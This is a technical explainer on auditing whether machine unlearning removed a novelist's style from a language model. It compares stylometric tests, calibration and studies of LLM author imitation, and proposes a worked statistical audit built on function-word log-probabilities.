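An auditor can also inspect that evidence, because the score is a sum over tokens. In one academic author's papers, the highest-scoring sequences included "enough to be" followed by an adverb and a verb, and the full pattern appeared in nobody else's papers. In the chat logs, one writer stood out for opening messages with "she didn't". An auditor could use a list of the highest-scoring sequences to show a developer which of Stagg's constructions remain in the model's stories.

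LambdaG is less sensitive to a poor choice of reference texts than the impostors method is, but using academic papers as the reference for chat logs still cut its accuracy by about 0.27. Nini and colleagues have tested it only on English.

### Turning a score into evidence

A raw LambdaG score looks like a log-likelihood ratio but greatly overstates the evidence. On a base-10 scale, a score of 4 would mean odds of 10,000 to 1. Barlow, Nini and Manino (2026) report in *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* that many raw scores were between 50 and 100, and the largest was above 3,300. They suspect repetition is the cause. The formula counts the tenth use of a construction as new evidence, although a writer who has used it nine times is likely to use it again.

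The usual remedy is calibration. The analyst runs the test on many pairs of texts whose authorship is known, and fits a line $\Lambda=\alpha+\beta\lambda_G$ that turns raw scores into realistic log-likelihood ratios. A standard measure of the result is the log-likelihood-ratio cost:

$$C_{\text{llr}}=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{same author}}\big[\log_2(1+1/R)\big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{different authors}}\big[\log_2(1+R)\big],$$

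where $R$ is the likelihood ratio that the test gives a pair of texts, and each $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the pairs of that kind. A test that always answered "no evidence either way" would give every pair a ratio of 1 and have a cost of 1. Perfect evidence would cost 0, and anything above 1 is misleading. In Nini and colleagues' results, calibration lowered the cost from 2.0 to 0.25 for chat logs and from 18.0 to 0.89 for academic papers. So even a calibrated score says little about who wrote an academic paper.

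Calibration requires pairs of texts like those in the case, which can be hard to find. Barlow and colleagues therefore tried two corrections that don't require such pairs. One divides the score by the square root of the number of tokens in the questioned text. The other, the Hapax Correction, multiplies the score by the number of items that occur only once in the masked text, then divides it by the number of tokens. A score of 60 on a 1,000-token story with 50 such items would become 1.9 with the first correction and 3.0 with the second. Averaged over fifteen datasets, the Hapax Correction did better than calibration in about 45% of tests.

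Barlow and colleagues also varied the length of the texts. For text messages, LambdaG worked fairly well with 200 tokens on each side, but with only 100 tokens of known writing, the Hapax Correction gave misleading results. For emails with 9,500 tokens on each side, both corrections reduced the cost to about 0.05.

Repetition can also inflate an imitation's score. Jamie Starbuck murdered his wife Debbie and then sent emails in her name. He imitated her use of semicolons but used more of them than she did. In an uncorrected LambdaG score, every extra semicolon could count as further evidence that Debbie wrote the emails. A model that overuses Stagg's "upon" could get a high score in the same way, so an auditor should check whether a result depends on one or two constructions.

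Like LambdaG, the impostors method and style embeddings need calibration. The impostors method gives a score between 0 and 1, and style embeddings give a similarity, but neither is a probability that the candidate wrote the text. If a developer reports that a model's stories have a "similarity of 0.4" to the source, the number is hard to interpret without the range of scores for texts by the source and by other people.

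### Learned style embeddings

A style embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text. The network is trained to produce similar lists for texts by the same author. LUAR, a well-known example, was trained on Reddit comments by a million users. It divides a text into 16 equal segments, takes 32 tokens at random from each, and turns all the samples into one list of 512 numbers. An analyst compares two texts by the distance or the angle between their lists.

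To adapt LUAR to their datasets, Nini and colleagues trained it further on pairs of texts with the loss

$$L=y\,d+(1-y)\max(0,\,m-d),$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two lists, $y$ is 1 for a same-author pair and 0 otherwise, and $m$ is a margin, which they set to 2. The loss pulls texts by one author together, and pushes texts by different authors apart until they are at least $m$ apart. Nothing in it distinguishes style from subject. If an author always writes about boats, a network can lower the loss by recognising boats.

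The table compares accuracy on six of the twelve datasets. LambdaG and the impostors method both used masked text.

| Texts (average tokens, known and questioned) | LambdaG | Impostors | LUAR, full text | LUAR, masked text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant and other reviews (139, 167) | 0.765 | 0.650 | 0.746 | 0.706 |
| Film reviews (690, 366) | 0.796 | 0.778 | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Blogs (740, 882) | 0.891 | 0.827 | 0.902 | 0.792 |
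| News articles (680, 942) | 0.705 | 0.676 | 0.812 | 0.583 |
| Emails (763, 882) | 0.906 | 0.823 | 0.719 | 0.750 |
| Forum posts on different subjects (2,306, 2,114) | 0.873 | 0.689 | 0.614 | 0.680 |

LUAR works well on short texts. On the shortest reviews it was almost ten percentage points more accurate than the impostors method, though LambdaG was slightly better still. Its largest lead over LambdaG was on news articles, and that lead disappeared when the researchers masked the content words. Reporters tend to cover the same subjects for years, so LUAR was probably identifying them by subject. LUAR was also trained on ordinary text, which may explain some of the drop on masked text.

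The forum posts give clearer evidence. Nini and colleagues chose them so that two posts by the same person came from different communities, one on statistics and one on academic life, while posts by different people came from the same community. Judging authorship by topic would therefore give the wrong answer. LUAR did worse with the full text than with masked text.

This is a serious weakness in an audit of unlearning. If a model stopped writing about fishing ports but kept writing sentences like Stagg's, its stories could score as less similar to hers on LUAR, and the developer could mistake a change of subject for a change of style. An auditor who uses LUAR should give the models the same prompts, on subjects Stagg never wrote about, and check the result against a masked test.

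### Predictive comparison

Stropkay and colleagues used predictive comparison to study eight novelists. Each held-out book had its lowest loss under its own author's model.

The novelists were Jane Austen, L. Frank Baum, Charles Dickens, F. Scott Fitzgerald, Herman Melville, Ruth Plumly Thompson, Mark Twain and H. G. Wells. For each novelist, the researchers held out one book at random and took a passage from each of the novelist's other books, in proportion to the book's length, for a total of 643,041 tokens. They trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on these passages until its loss fell to 3.0, so that all the models fitted their training text about equally well. They repeated the procedure ten times with different random choices, and every held-out book matched the right author each time.

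The losses also give a distance between two authors. If $L_j(i)$ is the average loss of author $j$'s model on author $i$'s work, then

$$d(i,j)=\tfrac12\big[L_j(i)-L_j(j)+L_i(j)-L_i(i)\big].$$

Some authors are harder to predict than others, so the method subtracts each model's loss on its own author. It placed Baum and Thompson, who both wrote Oz books, close together. It still attributed the fifteenth Oz book to Thompson, as most scholars now do, although the publisher had credited Baum. It also correctly attributed a non-Oz book by each of them, which suggests that the models had learned more than the setting.

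A version that takes less computation starts with a model already trained on English and trains a copy a little further on each author's writing. *Attributing authorship via the perplexity of authorial language models* (Huang, Murakami and Grieve, 2025) used this method and matched or beat the best earlier methods on several standard tests. It measured perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the loss and therefore ranks the candidates in the same order as the loss does. Some candidates' texts totaled only about 36,000 tokens, less than a tenth of the text per novelist in the other study.

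### Which words carried the authors' styles

Stropkay and colleagues trained one set of models on function words alone, one on content words alone, and a third on parts of speech. The table shows how clearly each author's model separated the author's own books from other people's. The numbers are t-statistics (the average gap in loss divided by its uncertainty), and an asterisk marks p < 0.001.

| Author | Full text | Content words only | Function words only | Parts of speech only |
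|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austen | 50.6* | 25.5* | −0.5 | 5.7* |
| Baum | 48.4* | 20.6* | 9.0* | 0.0 |
| Dickens | 16.4* | 8.0* | 3.7 | 4.4* |
| Fitzgerald | 25.9* | 11.2* | 11.5* | 0.4 |
| Melville | 23.4* | 1.3 | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| Thompson | 22.4* | 3.3 | 10.2* | 1.1 |
| Twain | 16.7* | 8.7* | 6.3* | 2.4 |
| Wells | 35.7* | 15.8* | 4.5* | 4.1* |

Content words were enough for six of the eight authors, function words for five, and parts of speech for only three. These counts depend on a strict threshold, which Dickens narrowly missed for function words, with a p-value of 0.0017.

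The differences between authors matter more for an audit than the totals. Austen could be recognised by her content words and sentence patterns but not by her function words, so an auditor who counted only function words could pass a model that still wrote like her. Thompson was much easier to recognise by function words than by content words. Melville could be recognised from the full text but not from any of these features alone, so his style seems to lie in how the words combine.

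Huang and colleagues conclude that content words, especially nouns, carry more information about authorship than function words do. This seems to conflict with LambdaG, which performed better when Nini and colleagues masked content words. The two results are compatible if nouns help mainly by revealing what someone writes about. Huang and colleagues removed names and other obvious signs of topic, but a journalist who covers oil prices will still write "barrel" more often than a colleague who covers banks. Some noun choices also reflect style, such as "quay" rather than "dock", and masking removes those too.

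Function words therefore account for part of an author's distinctive style, and how large a part varies by author. Before testing a model for Stagg's style, an auditor should find out which tests can distinguish her own novels from those of similar writers, because a test that can't do this can't show that the model has stopped writing like her.

### Reading style from the model under test

An auditor can use predictive comparison in two ways. The auditor can train small models on Stagg and on her rivals, and see which has the lowest loss on the audited model's stories. This needs only generated text from the audited model. The auditor can also measure the audited model's own loss on a held-out text by Stagg, such as an unpublished manuscript, and compare it with a retrained reference's loss. This second method requires the probabilities that both models give to each token. An ordinary chat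 window doesn't show these, so the auditor needs the developer's help or a copy of both models.

The comparison has to allow for unlearning making the model worse at predicting text in general. In an invented example, the unlearned model has a loss of 3.10 nats per token on Stagg's manuscript and 3.25 on novels by her contemporaries, while the reference model has 3.14 and 3.20. The unlearned model is worse than the reference by 0.05 on the other writers but better by 0.04 on Stagg. This relative advantage of 0.09 on her prose suggests that some of her influence remains. A real audit would need several reference models.

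Because the loss is an average over tokens, the auditor can also compute it for function words alone, without retraining anything. Huang and colleagues similarly compare each token's log-probability under one author's model with its average under the other authors' models. The audited model still receives the whole sentence, so the function-word loss measures how well it predicts words such as Stagg's "upon" in context.

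This method, too, is weakest when the genre or subject changes. Stropkay and colleagues mostly tested each author on books of the same kind, and cite earlier work in which such methods performed poorly when the training and test texts differed. A low loss is also harder to explain than a Delta result, which can be traced to particular words.

### Choosing a test

| Test | What the auditor needs | How much text | Main known error |
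|---|---|---|---|
| Delta | Generated text | Several thousand words or more | One candidate is always nearest |
| Impostors | Generated text and impostors of the same genre | About 500 words or more | Fails with the wrong genre |
| LambdaG | Generated text and a reference corpus | A few hundred tokens or more | Raw scores overstate the evidence |
| LUAR | Generated text | Samples up to 512 tokens from each text | Can mistake topic for style |
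| Predictive comparison | The model's probabilities and held-out text, or generated text and a model of each author | Tens of thousands of tokens per author, or over 600,000 if training from scratch | Sensitive to genre, and hard to interpret |

For a novelist such as Stagg, predictive comparison on a held-out manuscript is the best choice if the developer provides the probabilities. Her eleven novels are long enough to train a model of her style and use it to score the audited model's stories. Delta is also useful because the auditor can request as many stories as the test needs, and anyone can check the arithmetic. LambdaG can show which constructions remain. The impostors and reference texts should be crime novels of the same period.

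A blogger may have left only a few hundred posts, each too short for Delta to be reliable and together too few to train a model from scratch. LambdaG, with other bloggers as the reference, is a better main test. LUAR was slightly more accurate on blogs, but its accuracy fell from 0.902 to 0.792 on masked text, so it is better as a second test. If the blogger has written something since the model's training ended, the auditor can also use it as held-out text for predictive comparison.

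A persona needs a different comparison. Inspector Pell's lines are Stagg's writing, so a test of his dialogue against other novelists' characters might detect Stagg instead of Pell. The auditor should compare Pell's dialogue with that of Stagg's other characters. For an assistant's personality, the known writing can be the original model's answers, and the reference can be other assistants' answers to the same prompts. LambdaG is a reasonable first choice because it did best on chat logs, although people wrote those logs. None of these tests measures attitudes directly. A sycophantic model could stop using its favourite phrases and still agree with everything its users say, so people or a judge model should also read the answers.

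## Why a model's own writing cannot clear it

An auditor can test the style claim by asking the model for stories in Stagg's style and checking whether a stylometric test attributes them to her. An attribution to Stagg would count against the claim, but a failure to attribute the stories to her may tell the auditor very little, because even models with nothing removed often fail to reproduce the style of an author they are asked to imitate. That failure is informative after unlearning only if the same test attributed the original model's stories to Stagg.

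Suppose the test attributes a share $s$ of the original model's imitations to her. If unlearning changed nothing and the stories are independent, the chance that the test attributes none of $n$ new stories to her is $(1-s)^n$. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) reports success rates of 32.5% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 2.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. With 40 stories, this result would occur in about one in seven million audits at Gemini's rate and in 36% of audits at Claude's. Three of the six models never succeeded, and the test would attribute no stories by such a model to her, whatever the developer had done to it.

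### Imitating product reviewers

Gupta and Ishihara used LUAR to measure the distance between Amazon reviews of about 700 words. On average, two reviews were 0.197 apart if the same person wrote them and 0.371 apart if different people did. A threshold of 0.265 best separated same-author pairs from different-author pairs. From 2,144 reviewers, they chose the 100 most consistent, whose own reviews were all within that threshold of one another.

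Each model read three reviews by one person and wrote a new one about a different kind of product. The models received either a simple instruction to write in the same style or a longer prompt that listed features such as sentence rhythm and vocabulary and included a ban on copying. Each model wrote 400 reviews in all. The table shows how many reviews fell within the threshold and how many of their sentences exactly matched one in the example reviews.

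| Model | Judged to be by the reviewer | Exact matches, simple prompt | Exact matches, copying forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.5% | 743 | 690 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% | 11 | 17 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.5% | 38 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 0% | 13 | 1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% | 34 | 47 |

Gemini's lead seems to come largely from copying. The reviewers repeated themselves too, but comparing each person's first three reviews with their other three found only 58 exact matches. Claude's imitations were about as far from the target's reviews as a different person's reviews would be, and the four other models' imitations were further away.

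Five of the six models imitated a person significantly more closely when that person's own reviews resembled one another. How much the person differed from other reviewers had no reliable effect. Stagg's eleven novels are about one detective, so she may be fairly easy to imitate, but an auditor can't assume that. Gupta and Ishihara ran their tests in December 2025 and January 2026, and newer models may do better.

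### Emails, tweets and blogs

Zeng and Nini gave GPT-4o samples of a person's writing and had it rewrite another text in that person's style. They used one source text for each of three genres (emails, text messages and tweets), so within a genre the content was the same for every person imitated. The four prompting methods ranged from a single sentence to a procedure in which the model drafted several plans and passages and voted on them. Results from six verification methods, including LambdaG and LUAR, mostly favoured the rewrites being by someone other than the person imitated. No prompting method was consistently better than the others.

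For emails, LUAR was better at rejecting GPT-4o's imitations than emails written by other people. Zeng and Nini suggest that it may have been detecting machine writing as well as comparing authors. People reuse favourite words and phrases, and GPT-4o's imitations were more varied than the writing of the people it imitated. A test could therefore reject a story because it reads like machine writing, even if the story contains some of Stagg's habits.

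The genre also matters a great deal. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, tested six models on the writing of 400 ordinary people. Each model received five samples of a person's writing and a summary of another text by that person, and wrote its own version of that text. A verification model then judged whether the new version and the original had the same author. The researchers repeated the test for four of the models with the summary alone. The results for GPT-4o were typical:

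| Genre | Judged to have the same author, with five samples | With the summary alone |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 95.3% | 93.1% |
| Emails | 96.2% | 85.0% |
| Forum posts | 63.7% | 56.7% |
| Blogs | 19.4% | 8.2% |

The last column shows how much the subject influenced the verdicts. A model that had seen none of a journalist's writing still passed 93% of the time, so the high score for news is weak evidence of imitation. The five samples raised the pass rate by only about two points for news, but by 11 for emails and blogs. Giving the models up to ten samples made little difference.

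If an audit used this verifier on news articles, it could wrongly conclude that a model had kept a journalist's style. On blogs, it could wrongly clear a model that still had all of the author's style.

### The model's own style

These studies mostly concern people whose writing the models had probably seen little of in training, apart from the samples in the prompt, but Stagg's model trained on all her novels. *Beyond the surface* (2025) is closer to her case because it tested GPT-4o, which had almost certainly trained on *Frankenstein*. It examined 45 pieces that GPT-4o wrote on themes from Ernest Hemingway and Mary Shelley. The pieces captured some surface traits of both writers, as measured by the 1,000 most frequent words and several other features. Examples in the prompt brought the imitations closer to the originals, but they still overlapped a good deal with GPT-4o's ordinary prose.

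A model's ordinary prose can be distinctive. *Stylometric comparisons of human versus AI-generated creative writing* (O'Sullivan, 2025) applied Delta to the 100 most frequent words in short stories written from the same two prompts, 250 by crowd workers and 130 by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3. Each model's stories formed a tight cluster, while the human stories were spread out. This is partly to be expected, because the human stories came from many people, and one novelist's stories would probably cluster too. The stories were also only 150 to 500 words long, which is short for Delta. But the clusters suggest that each model has steady habits with common words, which it would have to overcome to imitate Stagg.

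Gupta and Ishihara found similar differences in their reviews. A classifier that used only word frequencies told the six models and the human reviewers apart with 87% accuracy. Contractions such as "I've" and "it's" were among its most useful features. Several contractions appear twice in the published list, probably once with a straight apostrophe and once with a curly one, so some of the accuracy may come from typography.

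Models also repeat themselves from one text to the next. *Decoding AI Authorship* (Alsadhan, 2026) compared 3,000 of Donald Trump's tweets with 3,000 imitations written by Gemini 1.5 Pro. The reported ratios imply about 5,100 different words in the real tweets and about 630 in the imitations. The imitations covered only economics and healthcare, which explains some of the gap. Even so, forty stories from one model may provide much less evidence than forty independent ones, so the chances calculated earlier for Gemini and Claude are rough.

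### When imitation succeeds

The strongest evidence that models can imitate novelists comes from *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025). The researchers asked 28 writers from leading US creative-writing programmes to imitate 50 acclaimed authors in passages of up to 450 words. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions, which included 20 excerpts by the author and a description of the author's style. For 30 living authors, they also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the author's complete works, leaving out the passages that the imitations were based on.

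Readers then saw a passage by the author and two imitations, one by a human and one by a model, without knowing which was which. They chose the imitation that better captured the author's style. The expert readers were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and the general readers were 516 college graduates.

| Readers | How the model imitated the author | Odds ratio | Approximate share choosing the model |
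|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Prompt with examples | 0.16 | 29% |
| Experts | Fine-tuning | 8.16 | 74% |
| General readers | Prompt with examples | 1.06 | 51% |
| General readers | Fine-tuning | 16.65 | 80% |

The odds ratios can seem larger than the preferences behind them. They divide the odds that readers chose the model by the odds that they chose the human. If readers choose the model with probability $p$, the ratio is

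$$\frac{p/(1-p)}{(1-p)/p}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2.$$

A ratio of 8.16 therefore means that experts chose the model about 2.9 times as often as the human, not eight times as often.

Fine-tuning also made the writing much harder to detect. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97% of the passages from prompted models but only 3% of those from fine-tuned ones. The fine-tuned passages shared little wording with the originals, so copying does not seem to explain the readers' preference. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) describes a similar reversal, but it draws on the same experiment, so it isn't independent evidence.

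The readers compared the models' writing with human imitations, not with the authors' own work. A passage could therefore beat a student's imitation of Margaret Atwood and still fail an authorship test against her novels. The fine-tuned models also had an advantage because they had trained on complete works, while the human writers' instructions included only 20 excerpts.

In *Generation, Evaluation, and Explanation of Novelists' Styles with Single-Token Prompts*, Rezaei, Rajaei Moghadam and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write sentences like those of Dickens, Austen, Twain, Alcott and Melville. They tested the results with a statistical classifier trained on genuine sentences, and it found the novelists' patterns. But the classifier could have relied partly on subject matter, since a sentence about a whaling ship would suggest Melville whatever its style.

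### Continuing a text

Models can also imitate a writer's style well without further training if they continue a text instead of following an instruction. *How Well Do LLMs Imitate Human Writing Style?* (Jemama and Kumar, 2025) tested five models on student essays and counted how often a verification program classified the model's text as the student's.

| What the model received | Success rate across the five models |
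|---|---|
| Statistics about the student's style | 3.1–6.9% |
| One paragraph by the student | 67.6–94.7% |
| Two paragraphs by the student | 91–100% |
| The first half of an essay, to continue | 96.9–100% |

These figures are probably too high as a measure of style. Jemama and Kumar built the verifier from pairs of passages, and took each same-author pair from the beginning and end of a single essay, so the verifier could learn that two passages on the same subject have the same author. A model that continues an essay about tax policy will usually keep writing about tax policy. Subject may not explain everything, because the prompts with one or two paragraphs told the models to change the subject, but some models may have stayed closer to the original subject than instructed.

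Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, avoided that problem by measuring grammatical features. They gave 16 models the first 500 words of texts in many genres and compared each continuation with the human author's own. The comparison used 67 features, such as past-tense verbs and pronouns, combined into six dimensions, such as how narrative a text is. Most models shifted the style in similar ways, including towards more informational writing, but some reproduced the original style very closely.

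Base models, which have learned only to predict text, generally kept the style better than models also trained to follow instructions. However, the six dimensions describe kinds of writing, such as fiction or news, and do not identify individual authors, so a model could score well by continuing a crime novel as a typical crime novel.

### Ability and display

These experiments suggest that a model may be able to imitate an author even if it doesn't do so when a user asks for that author's style. Training to follow instructions gives the model a style of its own, which can hide what it learned from novels. The model may also decline the request. Chakrabarty and colleagues note that some developers block requests for work "in the style of" particular authors. Asking the model to continue a passage, or training it further, can weaken either obstacle.

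The extra training may instead have taught GPT-4o styles it didn't already have, which would also explain the fine-tuning results. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that success was almost unrelated to how much text an author had written. This might mean that the models needed little teaching, or that a style is quick to learn from any large sample. Training the models on other novelists would help distinguish the two explanations. There is already some evidence of hidden memory for copied passages. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found that further training can restore a chat model's recall of books it had memorised but did not normally reproduce. A similar test of style would need to show that the model writes like an author who was not in the new training data.

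For Stagg, the auditor could run a relearning test by training the unlearned model and a retrained reference on other crime writers' novels, then checking which writes more like her. This training might remove the assistant's usual style without teaching hers. Fine-tuning on her own novels would be useless, because it could teach her style to almost any model.

### Testing the original model first

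The auditor should first run every planned prompt on the original model. If the test rarely attributes that model's stories to Stagg, the auditor should change the prompts or the test before looking at the unlearned model.

The auditor can also replace the yes-or-no verdict with a measure of movement. Each model writes some plain crime stories and some in Stagg's style, and the auditor measures how much closer the request brings it to her novels:

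$$m=d(\text{plain stories},\text{Stagg})-d(\text{imitations},\text{Stagg}),$$

where $d$ is the average distance. Suppose the original model's plain stories are 0.48 from Stagg's novels and its imitations are 0.40 away, so $m=0.08$. After unlearning, the distances are 0.48 and 0.47, and $m$ falls to 0.01. With a threshold of 0.265, both models would get a clean result, and the auditor would miss the change.

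Unlearning may also lower $m$ by damaging the model's ability to imitate any author. The auditor should therefore repeat the measurement with several comparable novelists. If $m$ falls as much for them as for Stagg, the model has probably become worse at imitation in general. The auditor should also check the plain stories for Stagg's habits, since a model that uses those habits in all its crime fiction could have a small $m$ and still write like her.

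### Adding continuations

An audit should include continuations as well as instructions, because a model may do much better at one than the other. A short opening may not be enough. When Wang and colleagues added up to 50 words of the original text to their prompts, the share of forum posts judged to have the same author rose from 68% to 73%, but fell from 95% to 91% for emails and from 19% to 15% for blogs. The 500 words that Milička and colleagues used are a better starting point.

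Continuations have a drawback because the opening shows the model how Stagg writes. A model that had never trained on her work could pick up some of her habits from those 500 words. The auditor should therefore give the same openings to retrained references and see whether the unlearned model stays closer to her style than they do. Openings from an unpublished manuscript are best, because a published passage might prompt the model to recite the next page. The test should cover only the new text and mask its content words.

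### Separating copying from imitation

The auditor also needs to check for copying before interpreting any high score. Gupta and Ishihara did this partly by comparing three-word sequences. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of such sequences in two sentences, their overlap is

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|},$$

the number of sequences they share divided by the number of different sequences in both together. One reviewer had written "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part", and a model wrote "Convincing the developers to implement it is the hard part". The sentences share five sequences out of ten, so the overlap is 0.5. An embedding might treat this as a good imitation, but the model has only replaced a name.

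Novels by the same author normally repeat some wording, so the right baseline is how much Stagg's novels overlap with one another. The auditor can then remove sentences from the model's writing that exceed that level and score the rest again. If the original model's resemblance to Stagg disappears along with the copied sentences, a lower score after unlearning is evidence that the model lost her text rather than her style. Copying from examples in the prompt is evidence of neither, because a model never trained on her novels could also copy them.

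### Using the model's probabilities

Measuring a model's probabilities on held-out text avoids many of these problems. The auditor measures how well the model predicts each word Stagg wrote, so the result doesn't depend on whether the model refuses to imitate her or can overcome its usual style in a whole story. The model can't copy from a manuscript it has never seen, and the subject is the same for every model in the comparison.

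Some evidence suggests that a model's probabilities reveal more about style than its answers do. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) gives a model one example of a person's writing and measures how probable this makes another text. A higher probability suggests that the example's style helped the model predict the text, so the two may have the same author. The paper contrasts this with asking a model to analyse the style, which works poorly, at least for models of moderate size. Stropkay and colleagues likewise identified all eight of their novelists from the models' losses, without asking the models to write anything.

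Training as an assistant may have made the model worse at predicting fiction in general, and this can still affect its probabilities. The comparison with her contemporaries' novels and the retrained references helps to allow for this. If the developer applied the unlearning to a base version of the model and still has that version, the auditor should test it too.

Without access to probabilities, the auditor has to rely on generated stories, which are better evidence against the style claim than for it. If a masked test repeatedly attributes new, uncopied stories to Stagg rather than to similar novelists, the style claim is probably false. The retraining claim could still be true if the model learned the style from her imitators.

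## Carrying out an audit, with a worked example

When a developer does provide probabilities, an auditor can test the retraining claim on writing by Stagg that the model was never trained on. Nobody appears to have published an audit of this kind for an author's style. *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Knowledge?* (2025) applies several auditing methods to unlearned models, but it tests for leftover knowledge, not style. Scharrenberg and Sun scored style, but only on passages that the models had just unlearned. The procedure below is therefore a proposal that combines parts researchers have tested separately.

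1. Agree in advance on the claim, the texts, the list of function words, and the largest remaining difference that would still count as removal (the margin).
2. Collect unseen text by Stagg and similar unseen text by several other crime novelists (the controls).
3. At each function word, record the probability that the original model, the unlearned model and a retrained reference give to the word the author actually wrote.
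4. Subtract the result for the controls from the result for Stagg.
5. Estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole documents.
6. Test whether the remaining difference is smaller than the margin.
7. Train the unlearned model and the reference a little further on neutral text, and measure again.

### The measurement

Suppose $w_1,\dots,w_n$ are the function words in the unseen text by author $a$, and $c_i$ is everything that comes before $w_i$ in the passage. The advantage of a model $M$ over the reference $R$ is

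$$A_M(a)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{p_M(w_i\mid c_i)}{p_R(w_i\mid c_i)},$$

and its excess on Stagg is

$$E_M=A_M(\text{Stagg})-A_M(\text{controls}).$$

Subtracting the controls takes out any advantage the model has on crime fiction in general.

Take the sentence "She stood upon the quay." If the original model gives "upon" a probability of 0.10 and the reference gives it 0.05, the word adds $\log 2=0.69$ nats to the sum. If they give "the" probabilities of 0.80 and 0.81, that word subtracts 0.01. For most function words the two probabilities are close, as they are for "the", so the average over a whole manuscript will be small.

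In *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023) tested the core of this measurement by asking whether other texts by a person are enough to tell that a model trained on that person's writing. They fine-tuned GPT-Neo models on Reddit comments, news sites and emails, and held out a tenth of each writer's texts. They averaged the log-likelihood ratio between the fine-tuned and pretrained models over those held-out texts. The averages separated writers in the training data from other writers, in some cases almost perfectly.

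However, they counted every word, and detection became much easier when a writer's texts shared something like an email signature. Restricting the sum to function words avoids this problem, but nobody has tested how much the restriction reduces sensitivity.

Their analysis also suggests how to present the text. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of the training texts is by one author, and the model has learned every author's writing perfectly. On a new text by that author, its total advantage over a model of everyone else's writing is greater than

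$$\log\alpha+K,$$

where $K$ is the average log-likelihood ratio between the author's writing and everyone else's over a text of that length. For an author who wrote one text in a thousand, $\log\alpha$ is $-6.9$. That penalty applies once per text, while $K$ grows with every page. A real model learns less than this, but the auditor should still score long passages rather than single sentences, so that the model has a chance to recognise whose prose it is reading. Stropkay and colleagues used pieces of 1,024 tokens.

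Their word list is less suitable. They took the function words from the stop-word list in scikit-learn, a programming library, and that list includes "fire", "bill" and "system". In a crime novel these can easily be content words, so the auditor should check any ready-made list by hand.

### The references and the margin

No unlearned model will match a reference model exactly, because even two reference models differ. In *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026) trained a small image classifier, made it forget ten images by several methods, and compared the results with a model retrained without those images. Three of their four statistical tests found a difference every time. But the same tests also found a difference between two models retrained without the images when one used a different batch size or half as many steps. An audit that rejects a model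 for any detectable difference would therefore reject models that had never seen the images.

The margin therefore has to be wider than the spread among legitimate references. To measure this spread, the auditor can train several references and calculate how far each one's excess against the others is from zero.

Ribero and colleagues instead tested whether the unlearned model is closer to the original or to the retrained one. Both retrained variants passed this test, as did one of the four unlearning methods. The test needs no margin, but it is lenient. If it were applied to a single number such as the excess, a model that had kept just under half of the original's excess would pass.

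Reference models should also go through the same stages of training as the original, in the same order. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, fine-tuned language models on the same four datasets in four different orders, then made them unlearn one of the datasets. With NPO on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the average log-probability of the unlearned answers fell by as little as 0.68 or as much as 3.45, depending on the order. It fell least when the model had learned the unlearned dataset last.

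Yu and colleagues conclude that methods that use only the forget set cannot guarantee a match with a retrained model. An auditor can still check whether one particular model matches, but a pass doesn't apply to another model with a different training history, even if the developer used the same method and novels.

For the worked example, suppose that the estate and the developer agree on a margin of 0.004 nats per function word. If function words make up about 48% of Stagg's prose, a 2,000-word chapter has about 960 of them, so the margin for the chapter is about 3.84 nats. After allowing for the controls, a model at this limit would make the function words of a typical chapter about 47 times as probable as the reference does. The estate might reasonably think this is too generous, but a stricter margin requires more text, and the example below is already demanding.

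The parties should fix the test texts at the same time as the margin. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) reports that TOFU's forget quality depends heavily on whether the evaluator scores the original answers or paraphrases of them. Someone who can choose the test texts after seeing the results can probably find texts that produce the outcome they want.

### The numbers

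Suppose Stagg left about 210,000 words of unpublished fiction, containing 100,000 function words. The table gives invented results in nats per function word.

| | Advantage on Stagg | Advantage on controls | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.020 | 0.002 | 0.018 |
| Unlearned model | 0.015 | 0.003 | 0.012 |

The original model is also slightly better than the reference on the controls, perhaps because training on eleven more crime novels made it better at crime fiction in general. After unlearning, the excess is two thirds of what it was before ($0.012/0.018$).

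To estimate the uncertainty, the auditor draws documents at random from the collection, with repeats allowed, until the sample has as many documents as the collection. The auditor then calculates the excess for that sample and repeats both steps a few thousand times. The standard deviation of the results is the standard error. Drawing individual words instead would make the standard error too small, because words in the same story share a narrator and a subject. Chapters of one novel have the same problem to a lesser degree, so separate stories and novels make better units. If there are several references, the auditor should also pick one at random each time.

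With a standard error of 0.003, the 95% interval for the remaining excess is

$$0.012\pm1.96\times0.003,$$

or about 0.006 to 0.018. The whole interval is above the margin of 0.004, so the auditor can report that the model fails. The share that remains is much less certain. To put an interval around it, the auditor would calculate both excesses in every sample and divide one by the other.

The fall of 0.006, from 0.018 to 0.012, doesn't depend on the reference, because both excesses contain the same reference probabilities, which cancel in the subtraction. Someone with only the original and unlearned models could therefore measure the fall, but couldn't tell whether an excess of 0.012 or none remained.

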